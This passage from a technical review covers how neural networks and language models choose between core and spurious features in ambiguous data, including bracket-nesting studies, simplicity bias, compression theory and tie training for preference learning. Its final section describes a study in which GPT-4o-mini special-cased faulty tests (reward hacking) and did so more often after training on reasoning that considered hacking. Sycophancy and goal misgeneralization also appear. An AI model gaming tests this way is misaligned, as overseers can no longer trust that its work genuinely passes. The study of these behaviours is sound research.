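The researchers ran two further tests of when the networks settled on an operation. In one, they made small random changes to the weights at different points in training, then continued training. The operation a network ended up with became resistant to these changes well before it was visible in the network's answers on the untrained pairs. In the other test, they taught networks one operation from an unambiguous sample, then continued training on the ambiguous pairs alone. About 7% of the networks partly lost the operation they had learned, while still answering every training pair correctly. Reversing the roles of the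 two groups gave 8%. A hypothesis tester could not drift like this without making an error. Gradient descent can cause such drift because it keeps changing the weights as long as the loss is above zero, which it can be even when every answer is right.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

A string of brackets is properly nested if every opening bracket pairs with a later closing one and none are left over. Nested strings always contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but `())(` has equal numbers and is not nested. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings as valid or invalid. The valid training strings satisfied both the nesting rule and the equal-count rule, and the invalid ones satisfied neither. The test used 1,000 strings on which the rules conflict because the counts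 are equal but the nesting is improper.

The networks varied in depth, number of attention components, weight decay, starting weights and the order of the data. All reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On the conflict test, 66 followed the counting rule perfectly, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of strings, but only three of them followed it on every string. Twelve one-layer networks used a third rule, calling a string valid if it began with an opening bracket.

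The paper presents these clusters as support for the view that a network either follows a rule or doesn't, rather than following it to some degree. The one-layer networks fit that description well. But the published counts imply that about 130 of the 180 deeper networks followed the nesting rule on between 10% and 90% of conflict strings. Many two-layer networks were near the top of that range, while the three-layer networks were spread widely. More weight decay made the behaviours more concentrated, so how sharply networks divide into groups depends partly on this training setting.

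The first-bracket rule is also hard to explain if a network holds only one rule. It would have failed on half of the invalid training strings, so the twelve networks used it only on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that it came from a leftover circuit that the networks had learned to suppress on familiar inputs. Many other one-layer networks seemed to follow the same rule for part of training and then switch to counting, which looks like testing one hypothesis after another. But a strict hypothesis tester would not have kept the rejected rule and returned to it later.

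Chance had a large influence. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, often altered the conflict score by at least 10 percentage points and sometimes by more than 90. Architecture also mattered. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of this work, reports that LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, consistently learned the nesting rule. A developer who trained one LSTM would see no sign that the data were ambiguous.

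The study also found that some attention components inside the networks attended more or less to brackets depending on whether the string so far had more closing brackets than opening ones. Only the nesting rule needs this information, and networks with such components were more likely to follow it. Kaufmann (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, likewise reports that attention patterns on this task can predict a network's behaviour without any intervention.

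Li and colleagues then replaced all attention with uniform attention. This weakened the nesting rule in networks with one type of component, as expected, but strengthened it in networks with another type. In the second group, the original attention had therefore been weakening the rule that it predicted. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.5 percentage points on average, so a test on those strings alone would have suggested that attention hardly mattered. Probes call for the same caution, because an encoded feature may support an answer, oppose it or have no effect on it.

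### A formula search and a network on the same data

*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) compares gradient descent with a search through explicit rules. Each training example has four numbers. In one class, the products $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ are both above 1, and in the other both are below 1, so either product is enough to classify the training data.

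Wetzel first ran *symbolic classification*, which builds whole formulas, changes them at random and keeps those that do well. It chose $x_1x_2$ and ignored the other product. He then trained a neural network on the same data and searched for a formula whose output changed in the same directions as the network's when the inputs changed. The best match was

$$x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$$

The network's output correlated strongly with this sum and only weakly with either product alone. Its boundary should lie near a sum of 2, which separates the classes perfectly. If the products are 3 and 0.5, the sum is 3.5 and the answer follows the larger product. If they are 1.2 and 0.5, the sum is 1.7 and the answer follows the smaller product. A learner that used only $x_1x_2$ would give the same answer in both cases.

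This is a very clear example of a blend, but the setup made one more likely. The two products were equally difficult and equally predictive, so neither had an advantage. The search also favoured short formulas, whereas the network was trained with a penalty on large weights and with random neurons switched off at each step, both of which encourage a network to rely on several features.

### Generalising from rules or from examples

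Psychologists distinguish a third way of classifying. Someone who uses a rule relies on the few features that determine the category. Someone who uses *exemplars* compares a new item with remembered examples across all its features. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted this distinction to networks by changing which combinations appear in training. In terms of the code detector, the test is always English code:

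| Condition | Training passages | A rule about code gives | Exemplars suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Spanish code, English prose | code, if the learner chose that rule | a tie |
| Zero shot | Spanish code, Spanish prose | code | code |
| Partial exposure | Spanish code, Spanish prose, English prose | code | a tie |

In partial exposure, the Spanish prose shows that language alone cannot determine the label. A learner that uses the simplest adequate rule should therefore classify English code correctly. A learner that compares examples finds that English code shares its content with one class and its language with the other. With $A$ for accuracy on the missing combination, the paper defines two measures:

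$$\text{feature bias} = A_{\text{conflict}} - 0.5, \qquad \text{exemplar bias} = A_{\text{zero shot}} - A_{\text{partial}}$$

On film reviews, the core feature was whether the review was positive, and the other was whether it contained the word "film". A recurrent network scored 19.7% in cue conflict, so it strongly preferred the word. It scored 84% in the zero-shot condition but only 30.1% after partial exposure, an exemplar bias of 0.54. Seeing the word in some reviews made the network much worse at judging unseen reviews. Some of this drop must come from how easy the word is to detect. But on celebrity photographs, networks still showed some exemplar bias after the researchers allowed for differences in difficulty between features.

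Networks trained on photographs to detect blond hair, with no blond men in the training set, correctly identified 50% of blond men at test. This rose to 68% when Dasgupta and colleagues also removed all the non-blond men from training. Gender could not become a cue for hair colour when the training set contained no men.

Rule-like behaviour here does not imply hypothesis testing. In partial exposure, a linear unit trained with the delta rule also ends with all its weight on the core feature, because that feature is always right. Accordingly, the added examples did not affect the paper's linear model, and small neural networks fell between that model and one built to compare examples. A hypothesis tester, in turn, might not look rule-based, because the rule "X only for Spanish code" also fits every training passage, and a learner that picks it gets English code wrong.

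The researchers also argue that exemplar bias is more than sensitivity to a spurious correlation, because networks did much better on other training mixtures with the same correlation of 0.58. But by the paper's formula, every other mixture with that correlation includes examples of the combination that partial exposure leaves out. The networks may have done better because they had already seen examples of the combination they were tested on.

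### How gradual learning can divide repeated runs

Under the delta rule, small differences in starting weights hardly affect how two redundant features share the credit. That is no longer true with more layers. Suppose each feature has its own chain of $L$ weights, all equal to $w_1$ for one feature and $w_2$ for the other, and the output is the sum of the two chains. If both features always agree with the label, gradient descent on squared error gives

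$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i^{L-1}\big(1 - w_1^L - w_2^L\big)$$

Both chains share the same error, so only the factor $w_i^{L-1}$ can make one grow faster than the other. Training leaves $w_1 - w_2$ unchanged with one layer, $w_1/w_2$ with two, and $1/w_1 - 1/w_2$ with three. The table shows what happens if $w_1$ starts at 0.010 and $w_2$ at 0.009.

| Layers of weights | Final share of the first feature | Final share of the second |
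|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.05% | 49.95% |
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If random starting weights favored each feature equally often, half of the three-layer networks would rely almost entirely on one feature and half on the other. Their results on a conflict test would match those of hypothesis testers who had each picked a rule at random. But in every run, both features gain strength from the first step, without any rule being tried and rejected.

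The order of the data can matter for the same reason. The equation uses exact gradients, but a network that trains on small batches receives slightly different updates in each run. An early batch that raised the second weight from 0.009 to 0.011 would reverse the outcome in the three-layer network, while the same change near the end of training would have almost no effect. So the large effects of data order in the bracket study do not favour hypothesis testing either. Real networks do not keep their features in separate chains, and many neurons can respond to both features. This is one reason a run can also end with a mixture, as in the XOR simulations, where some neurons carried the core feature and others the spurious one.

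## Which feature wins, and how the amount of data changes it

When two features are about equally easy to learn, the starting weights or the order of the data can determine which one a network relies on. But often one feature wins in nearly every run. Researchers usually say that the simpler feature wins, but they mean different things by "simple". Two recent lines of work measure simplicity. One estimates a strength for each feature from contests with other features. The other counts the bits needed to describe a rule, and predicts that the winner depends on the number of training examples.

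### Early evidence of simplicity bias

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on two-way tasks, such as telling the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Throughout training, they measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain. The measure uses mutual information, $I$, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

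$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L)$$

Here $F$ is the network's answer, $L$ the linear classifier's answer and $Y$ the label. The last term is the information about the label that the network's answer adds to the linear classifier's answer. Early in training this term was close to zero, so the linear classifier explained nearly all of the network's success. On one image task, the linear classifier still explained 80% of that success when the network reached the same performance, whereas a random classifier of equal quality would have explained 31%. The networks later learned more complex functions but kept doing well on the examples that the linear classifier got right. A learner that replaced one rule with another would not necessarily keep doing well on those examples.

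Simplicity can also be a property of the data a network uses. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained an image network on imitations of CIFAR10, a standard set of images in ten classes. One imitation kept only the mean and covariance of the pixels in each class. For about the first 50 steps, a network trained on it classified real images as well as one trained on real images. Networks trained on two more realistic imitations did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

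Refinetti and colleagues also analysed a single neuron whose decision boundary stays a straight line throughout training. Its function never becomes more complex, but it first uses the difference between the class means, then the covariances, then higher-order statistics. On this view, the spurious bit in the XOR task is simpler than the core feature because its average differs between the classes, while the two XOR bits differ between the classes only in their covariance.

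A third definition of simplicity is how quickly a network learns a feature. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, made small black-and-white images whose class could be identified from either of two cues. The less abstract cue was where the pixels clustered, and the more abstract one was a combination of three symbols, such as two crosses and a plus sign. A network trained on images with both cues scored 96% on images with only the pixel pattern and 33% on images with only the symbols, which is no better than guessing among three classes.

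When the pattern was wrong in 23% of the training images and the symbols were always right, the network still learned both cues. It scored 85% on symbols alone and 77% on patterns alone. Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that the network is biased towards the pattern because it is quicker to learn. Networks trained on only one cue needed about 95 passes through the data to learn the pattern and 849 to learn the symbols. The explanation isn't circular, because these times were measured without the two cues competing.

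Ease can also be defined in other ways. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) estimates each cue's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces its labels, and finds that networks tend to learn cues with lower complexity. Yunis starts from how the strengths of the components in the weight matrices change during training. These definitions may rank features differently. Geirhos and colleagues also doubt that ease depends on the solution alone. They compare it to changes in pronunciation, where what is easier to say depends on the speaker's anatomy and earlier experience of language, just as ease for a network depends on its architecture and training data.

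### A strength for each feature

The collection of Spanish code and English prose comes from a larger experiment, in which researchers tested 37 features of text against each other in pairs. The features included language, hedging, lying, capital letters and a planted nonsense word. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could fill all four cells of a two-by-two table. The researchers trained on one diagonal of each table, such as Spanish code and English prose, and separately on the other, English code and Spanish prose, which gave 1,326 contests. In each one they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to label passages X or Y, then tested it on the two cells left out of training.

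They scored each contest by the log-odds between the two labels. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be the log-odds in the two missing cells, counted as positive when the model favours the label that feature A implies. The score is their average, and the researchers found that a difference between two numbers, one for each feature, predicts it well:

$$D_{AB} = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{2} \approx s_A - s_B$$

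Suppose the model gives the label implied by language a probability of 98% for Spanish prose and 88% for English code. The log-odds are about 4 and 2, so language wins by their average, 3. A general preference for the label X would not affect this score, because it would raise one log-odds value and lower the other by the same amount.

The strengths $s$ work like chess ratings. If language beats code by 5 and code beats hedging by 3, language should beat hedging by 8. To test this, the researchers left out one pair at a time, estimated the strengths from the remaining pairs and predicted the missing score. They also ran the contests with linear probes trained on the same ambiguous passages, using activations averaged over each passage.

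| | Fine-tuned model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in left-out scores that the strengths explain ($R^2$) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Left-out pairs with the winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Cases where A beats B, B beats C, and A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Language and leetspeak (replacing some letters with digits) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn another feature that accompanied lies in its training set.

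A person designed these experiments and wrote up the results, but AI systems did most of the work in between, and the researchers did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but put the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. They worry most about the passages, which language models wrote and labelled and the researchers only spot-checked. The ranking was similar in four other language models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. It is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but flawed passages could bias the results for every model in the same way.

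### Why probes and fine-tuned models differ

For probes, a short calculation explains why one number per feature is enough. Suppose feature A moves the average activation by $+u_A/2$ when it has one value and $-u_A/2$ when it has the other, feature B does the same with $u_B$, and the two effects add up. In training the features always agree, so the average activations of the two classes differ by $u_A + u_B$. A strongly regularised linear probe weights the activations roughly in that direction. On a passage where A favours X and B favours Y, its score is

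$$(u_A + u_B)\cdot\frac{u_A - u_B}{2} = \frac{|u_A|^2 - |u_B|^2}{2}$$

The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further. If feature A moves them a distance of 3 and the other feature moves them 2, feature A wins by 2.5. The square of the distance plays the same role as the learning rate in the delta rule. The measured probe strengths fit this explanation well.

Feature strengths in fine-tuned models follow the activations less closely, and their rank correlation with the probe strengths was 0.63. Fine-tuning favoured short planted strings much more than expected from their small effect on the average activation. Fine-tuning changes the whole model, including its attention, so the model may learn to look for a cue that appears in only one place. Differences in activation at the last token, where the model is about to answer, correlated more strongly with the fine-tuning strengths,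 at 0.85.

A single number per feature also fails to explain some of the fine-tuning contests. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. In the probe calculation, reversing the correlation only changes the sign of $u_B$, so the score stays the same, and with probes the winning feature almost never changed. Such changes were more common for features that overlapped in the model's activations, but the researchers could not find the cause.

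The researchers also tried naming the intended feature in the prompt, for instance by asking the model to classify a passage by how many specific figures it contained. This technique, which is related to inoculation prompting, made the fine-tuned model rely more on the named feature in most cases, including most of those where that feature had been losing. The model relied less on a few of the strongest features when they were named. Probe results barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have changed how the model encoded it.

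Naming a feature is like giving the learner a hypothesis. Trabasso and Bower similarly described every dimension to their students beforehand. The associative account can also explain the effect of naming, if a model that already follows instructions starts with some weight on the named feature.

The graded scores themselves suggest a sum of associations, since a learner that adds up cues should win by more when the cues are less equal. But a single number per feature does not require summing. In the all-or-none model, the log-odds that a learner ends with A's rule instead of B's are

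$$\ln\frac{w_A}{w_B} = \ln w_A - \ln w_B$$

which is also a difference between one number for A and one for B. These log-odds describe how many learners adopt each rule, though, while the experiment measured how strongly a single model favoured one feature. If each model had picked one rule, the size of its score should not depend on the strength of the rule it had rejected. The measured scores did depend on both strengths, which favours summing.

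Results are harder to interpret when the two features are closely matched. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used, as it would if the model were testing hypotheses. But in about 40% of runs with closely matched features, the model gave nearly every passage the same label and used neither feature.

### What a rule costs in bits

In the contests, both features fit every label equally well, so the strengths mostly measure how easily a model picks up each feature. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that the evidence for each feature in the training data also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) combine the two factors in one formula in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*.

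The theory treats learning as data compression. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of $N$ examples to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a rule $p$, which takes $L(p)$ bits, and then corrects the rule's predictions. A label to which the rule gives probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot. If $c(p)$ is the average cost per label, the expected total is

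$$J(p,N) = L(p) + N\,c(p)$$

Under the *minimum description length* principle, the best rule is the one that takes the fewest bits to describe together with its errors. Describing the rule takes a fixed number of bits, but describing its errors takes more as the number of examples grows. A simple, imperfect rule should therefore be best when data are scarce, and a complex, accurate one when data are plentiful.

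For example, suppose "X for Spanish" takes 20 bits to describe and is right on 95% of passages, while "X for code" takes 300 bits and is always right. A sender using the Spanish rule needs 0.286 bits per label on average to send the labels, compared with one bit per label without a rule.

| Examples | No rule | Spurious rule | Core rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **10** | 23 | 300 |
| 100 | 100 | **49** | 300 |
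| 500 | 500 | **163** | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 306 | **300** |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,452 | **300** |

The core rule overtakes the spurious one at

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{c_{\text{spurious}} - c_{\text{core}}} = \frac{280}{0.286} \approx 980$$

If the two features always agree, the denominator is zero and the core rule never catches up. Noisy labels make it catch up later. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, both rules make errors, the difference between them shrinks to 0.115 bits per label, and the core rule needs about 2,430 examples to overtake the other rule.

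The number of counterexamples needed for the core rule to overtake depends only weakly on how common they are. It takes about 78 if they make up 20% of the data, 49 if they make up 5% and 35 if they make up 1%. In the contests between text features, the researchers also found that the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training set. Theories other than compression can also explain this. In the earlier delta-rule example, the spurious weight halved after about 3.5 counterexamples whether they made up 20%, 5% or 1% of trials. A hypothesis tester also gets one chance to change its rule at each counterexample.

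More data can also make a network worse. In the earlier 90%/80% environment, using both features saves about 0.105 bits per label compared with using the core feature alone. If adding the spurious feature makes the rule 20 bits longer, the total saving exceeds those 20 bits after about 190 examples. Marty and colleagues therefore expect a network to rely on simple shortcuts when it has little data, on the core feature when it has more, and on complex shortcuts when it has more still.

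### Testing the theory on coloured digits

No general method can find the shortest description of a rule, so Marty and colleagues estimate its cost from how quickly a network learns it. They train networks on larger and larger samples in which only one feature is informative, and test each network on the examples that come next. If $p_i$ is the network trained on the first $i-1$ examples and $p_N$ the final network, the cost is roughly

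$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i) - \log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

This adds up the extra loss from not yet having learned the rule. If that loss fell steadily from one bit per example to zero over the first 600 examples, the total would be 300 bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses description length similarly for probes, to measure both how accurately a probe can read a feature from a network and how much effort that takes.

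How hard a rule is to learn depends on the network as well as the rule. Marty and colleagues point out that earlier training could give the network a head start. Batch size might also matter, since Li and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured digits relied less on colour when batches were smaller.

The test used a similar task, in which networks had to tell whether a coloured digit was below five. In one version, the digit always indicated the correct label, and its colour did so on 75% of images. Networks relied on colour when trained on small samples and on the digit when trained on large ones.

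In a second version, 15% of the labels disagreed with the digit. Colour indicated opposite labels in two equally common groups of images, so it was useless alone. A column of pixels at the edge of each image showed one of 50 patterns found only in that image's group. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label. As the theory predicted, reliance on the digit rose with sample size, peaked, and then fell as the networks learned the patterns.

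Marty and colleagues repeated the test with different levels of noise and different numbers of patterns, and recorded the sample size at which the networks switched from relying more on one feature to relying more on the other. They measured reliance on a feature by how much accuracy fell when they shuffled it among the test images. The predicted and observed sample sizes had a correlation of 0.976. With more patterns, the switch came at a larger sample size, as the theory requires, although one caption in the paper says the opposite. The predictions came from training the same kind of network on one feature at a time, so comparing them with the results of training on both features was still a real test. Marty and colleagues used only small networks and simple images, because making the predictions takes a lot of computation.

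The agreement does not show that the networks were compressing their data. Each sample size had its own networks, which trained until they stopped improving. Larger samples mean more weight updates in each pass, so the core feature may have won only because the networks had more updates in which to learn it.

### A threshold without a choice

In the theory, the best rule changes abruptly at the threshold, which looks like a choice between hypotheses, but the networks' reliance on the two features changed gradually. Marty and colleagues suggest that networks near the threshold use a mixture of the two, which their theory leaves out because each of its candidate rules uses a separate set of features.

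A learner that only adds up cues can also have a threshold. Take a linear unit with a core feature that is always right and a spurious feature that is right on 80% of examples, and add a penalty on large weights. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* analyses linear models with a penalty of this kind, known as ridge regression. Suppose the spurious feature is easier to detect, so that weight on it incurs only a third of the penalty. With a penalty strength of 100, training minimises

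$$N\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w_c c - w_s s)^2\big] + 100\Big(w_c^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}w_s^2\Big)$$

The penalty acts like the cost of describing a rule, since its importance shrinks as the number of examples grows.

| Examples | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 42 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.08 |

When the features conflict, the unit follows the spurious feature if it has trained on fewer than about 42 examples and the core feature if it has trained on more. Its answers change abruptly at that point, but both weights change smoothly with the number of examples.

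Marty and colleagues averaged their results over ten networks for each small sample and three for each large one, so the gradual change they found could also come from averaging networks that each relied on one feature. Results for individual networks near the threshold would be better evidence.

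## Ambiguous rewards and preferences

A label gives the right answer for one input. Language models and game-playing agents often learn instead from rewards, which score the outcome of a whole sequence of actions. A reward doesn't identify which action led to it, or which feature of the outcome the trainer cared about. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions led to the reward.

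In *reinforcement learning*, or training on rewards, the network is a policy: it gives each possible action a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ in the current situation $s$. After an episode with actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and total reward $R$, the basic policy-gradient update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, usually the average reward. If the reward is above the baseline, the update makes every action in the episode more likely, whether or not that action helped.

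Suppose a model first writes or skips an irrelevant remark, then gives a right or wrong answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the remark. Each choice starts at 50%, the learning rate is 0.1 and the baseline is zero. If the model writes the remark and then answers correctly, the log-odds of the remark and of the right answer both rise by 0.05.

These accidents cancel on average if the model is right equally often with and without the remark, but in a single run the remark's probability still drifts. After 400 rewarded episodes, it would typically have moved to roughly 72% or 28%. A baseline stops the drift once the model earns the reward every time, because $R - b$ is then zero. The baseline has much the same role as the prediction in the delta rule.

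A baseline does not help if the remark happens to accompany right answers. Let $p$ be the probability of the remark, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ the chances of a right answer with and without it. The average push on the remark's log-odds is

$$p(1-p)(q_1 - q_0)$$

If the model starts out right 60% of the time after the remark and 40% of the time without it, the average update raises the remark's probability from 50% to about 77% over 500 episodes. By then the model is right 97% of the time with the remark and 91% without it. The remark now makes little difference to accuracy, but the reward never lowers its probability.

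A reward can also leave the goal ambiguous. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still headed for the corner. Every reward in training was correct, but "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" earned the same rewards. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The result fits both accounts of learning, since the agent could have settled on one rule or gradually come to rely mostly on the corner.

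### Why preferences can leave weight on a spurious feature

Much of the feedback for language models comes from a person or another model picking the better of two responses. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), these choices train a reward model, whose scores train the language model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model directly on the choices. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists long answers, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the spurious features that reward models exploit.

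Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that collecting more comparisons will not solve this. Their theory assumes that the model's utility (how much it favours a response) is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that training changes only the weights. Let $c$ and $s$ be the winner's lead over the loser in the core and spurious features. The margin $m$ and the loss on one pair are

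$$m = w_c c + w_s s, \qquad \ell = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$$

The theory also assumes that margins stay small and that true preferences depend only on the core features. Under these assumptions, the spurious weight is generally nonzero, even with unlimited data, if winners have more of the spurious feature on average or if differences in the spurious feature correlate with differences in the core feature.

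This may seem surprising, because in the earlier delta-rule example a spurious weight decayed to zero when the core feature was always right. The loss makes the difference. For small margins,

$$\ln(1+e^{-m}) \approx \tfrac{1}{8}(m-2)^2 + \text{constant}$$

so DPO behaves like squared error with a target of 2 for every pair, however much better the winner is. If raters reported the actual difference in quality and the model minimised squared error on that, quality alone would fit perfectly and the spurious weight would be zero.

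For example, suppose the better response leads by 1 or by 3 points of quality, equally often. It is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, and the length difference is always 1. Raters are unreliable, which keeps the margins small. The weights after unlimited data depend on how the raters make mistakes:

| Share of pairs in which raters pick the better response | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
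|---|---|---|
| 55%, whatever the difference in quality | 0.072 | 0.034 |
| 52.5% for a lead of 1, 57.5% for a lead of 3 | 0.100 | 0 |

The first group of raters is equally reliable on small and large leads, but a model that used quality alone would be three times as confident about the large ones. Length favours the better response equally in both cases, so giving it some weight improves the fit. The second group's reliability rises with the lead exactly as the model assumes, and using length doesn't improve the fit.

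The theorem holds only "generally", and some natural cases are exceptions. If all the features follow a joint bell-shaped distribution and the labels depend only on the core features, the two effects cancel exactly and the spurious weight is zero. When Moya and colleagues simulated such data, the spurious weight overshot the predicted value, then drifted down, but was still too high when training ended. Part of the reliance on spurious features in such cases may therefore come from stopping training early.

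Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) say in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* that the problem arises even when the data contain no mistaken preferences. This is harder to derive from the theorem, because if the labels are always right, training keeps raising the margins until the small-margin approximation fails. In the earlier example with the logistic loss, which DPO also uses, the spurious weight then stayed above zero, but its share of the output kept falling.

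### Training on ties

The proposed remedy, *tie training*, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. A coin flip decides the winner of each pair, and the loss function stays the same. The average loss on a tie is lowest when the margin is zero. Since the core features are equal, the margin depends only on the spurious weights, and bringing it to zero requires shrinking only those weights.

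In the example with the first group of raters, suppose 30% of the training pairs are ties whose responses differ in length by 1. The weight on length falls from 0.034 to 0.021. If the tied responses differ by 2 instead, it falls to 0.010. The weight on quality rises slightly in both cases, because the model relies less on length to predict what quality predicts.

More generally, let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs, $\lambda_0$ the average squared spurious difference in those pairs and $\sigma^2$ the same quantity for ties. If these are equal across all the spurious features, Moya and colleagues show that tie training leaves at most this fraction of the original spurious weights:

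$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

When $\sigma^2$ is five times $\lambda_0$, training with 10% ties leaves at most 64% of the spurious weight, and training with 30% ties leaves at most 32%. Simulations of linear models matched this formula.

Ties would not help a strict hypothesis tester. Their labels are random, so it picks the wrong response on half of them whichever rule it holds. In the earlier 90%/80% environment, a learner that switches after every error uses the core rule two thirds of the time. If 30% of its trials are ties, that share falls to 57%. An improvement from tie training is therefore evidence that a network adjusts graded weights.

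Tie training did improve neural networks. Moya and colleagues trained a small network on core and spurious features that a random nonlinear function had mixed together, so they were no longer separate inputs. After ordinary training, the network's accuracy was only about 25% when the spurious correlation was reversed, and more data of the same kind did not help. Tie training raised this to about 70% without reducing accuracy on data like the training set. However, the core features were noisy, so the spurious features carried real information about the right answer, and even an ideal learner would have used them, as in the 90%/80% environment. The test shows that ties reduce reliance on spurious features, but not that they do so through the mechanism in the theorem.

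The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose the better of two hotels. The core features included price, distance and star rating. The spurious features, such as building age and lobby size, correlated almost perfectly with quality in training. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Training | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
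|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ strongly in spurious features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Ties that differed less in the spurious features raised accuracy under the reversed correlation to only 77%. Both sets of ties added the same amount of data, so extra data alone does not explain the difference. A model that used only the core features should score about as well under the reversed correlation as in training, and one that used only the spurious features should be wrong nearly every time. The 64% falls between these two cases, which suggests that the model used both kinds of features, unless the figure averages over runs that behaved very differently.

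*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines which ties are worth including. It shows that a tie's effect on the spurious weights is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the trained model's margin on that tie. If the model already has no preference between the tied options, the tie produces no learning, just as a correctly predicted outcome produces none under the delta rule. Some ties increase reliance on spurious features because the features are correlated with one another.

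Their least resource-intensive method picks the ties where the model most strongly prefers one option. On a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In the same comparison on another task, where the safer of two responses always won and usually contained more emojis, accuracy was 68.4% for the chosen ties and 59.3% for the random ones.

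These experiments all used artificial spurious features that the researchers controlled. In real preference data, someone has to find responses that are equally good, and a judge who slightly favours long answers will rate a long, weaker answer equal to a short, better one. Training on such ties would leave some of the judge's bias in place. But nobody has to name the spurious features in advance, because training on ties reduces the weight of any feature that differs between the tied responses, at least in the simplest version of the theory.

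### Right answers with the wrong reasoning

A model can learn something unwanted from correct feedback on its final answer if it also learns from the steps before the answer. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a forum post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, tests this with *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the trainer did not intend.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing code that treated the faulty case as an exception, which the researchers counted as a hack. They first told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. They then fine-tuned the model, without that instruction, on only honest solutions and the reasoning it had written before each one.

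The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts, hacking fell. A language model had checked the solutions for hacks, and the researchers removed two or three that it had missed. The final set had only 146 examples, many of which they inspected by hand.

The likely cause is the reasoning in the training examples. In half of them the model mentioned the test cases, in about a third it said it intended to pass them, and in a fifth it noted that one was wrong. In one example, it considered adding a condition to get around the faulty tests, then wrote the correct function. Every final answer was honest, but training on the reasoning before it made the model more likely to think about hacking. There was no control model trained on the same answers without the reasoning.

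Another possible cause is *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another's outputs that isn't visible in them. This seems to work best between models with the same origin, so the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. GPT-4o also began to hack more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less than before this training, but more than they did after training with the instruction left in. Subliminal learning therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

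According to the post, this almost certainly isn't why leading models hack today. The experiment also used ordinary fine-tuning on selected text rather than reinforcement learning, but a policy-gradient update would likewise raise the probability of the reasoning that came before a rewarded answer.

### Reasoning that outlives its use
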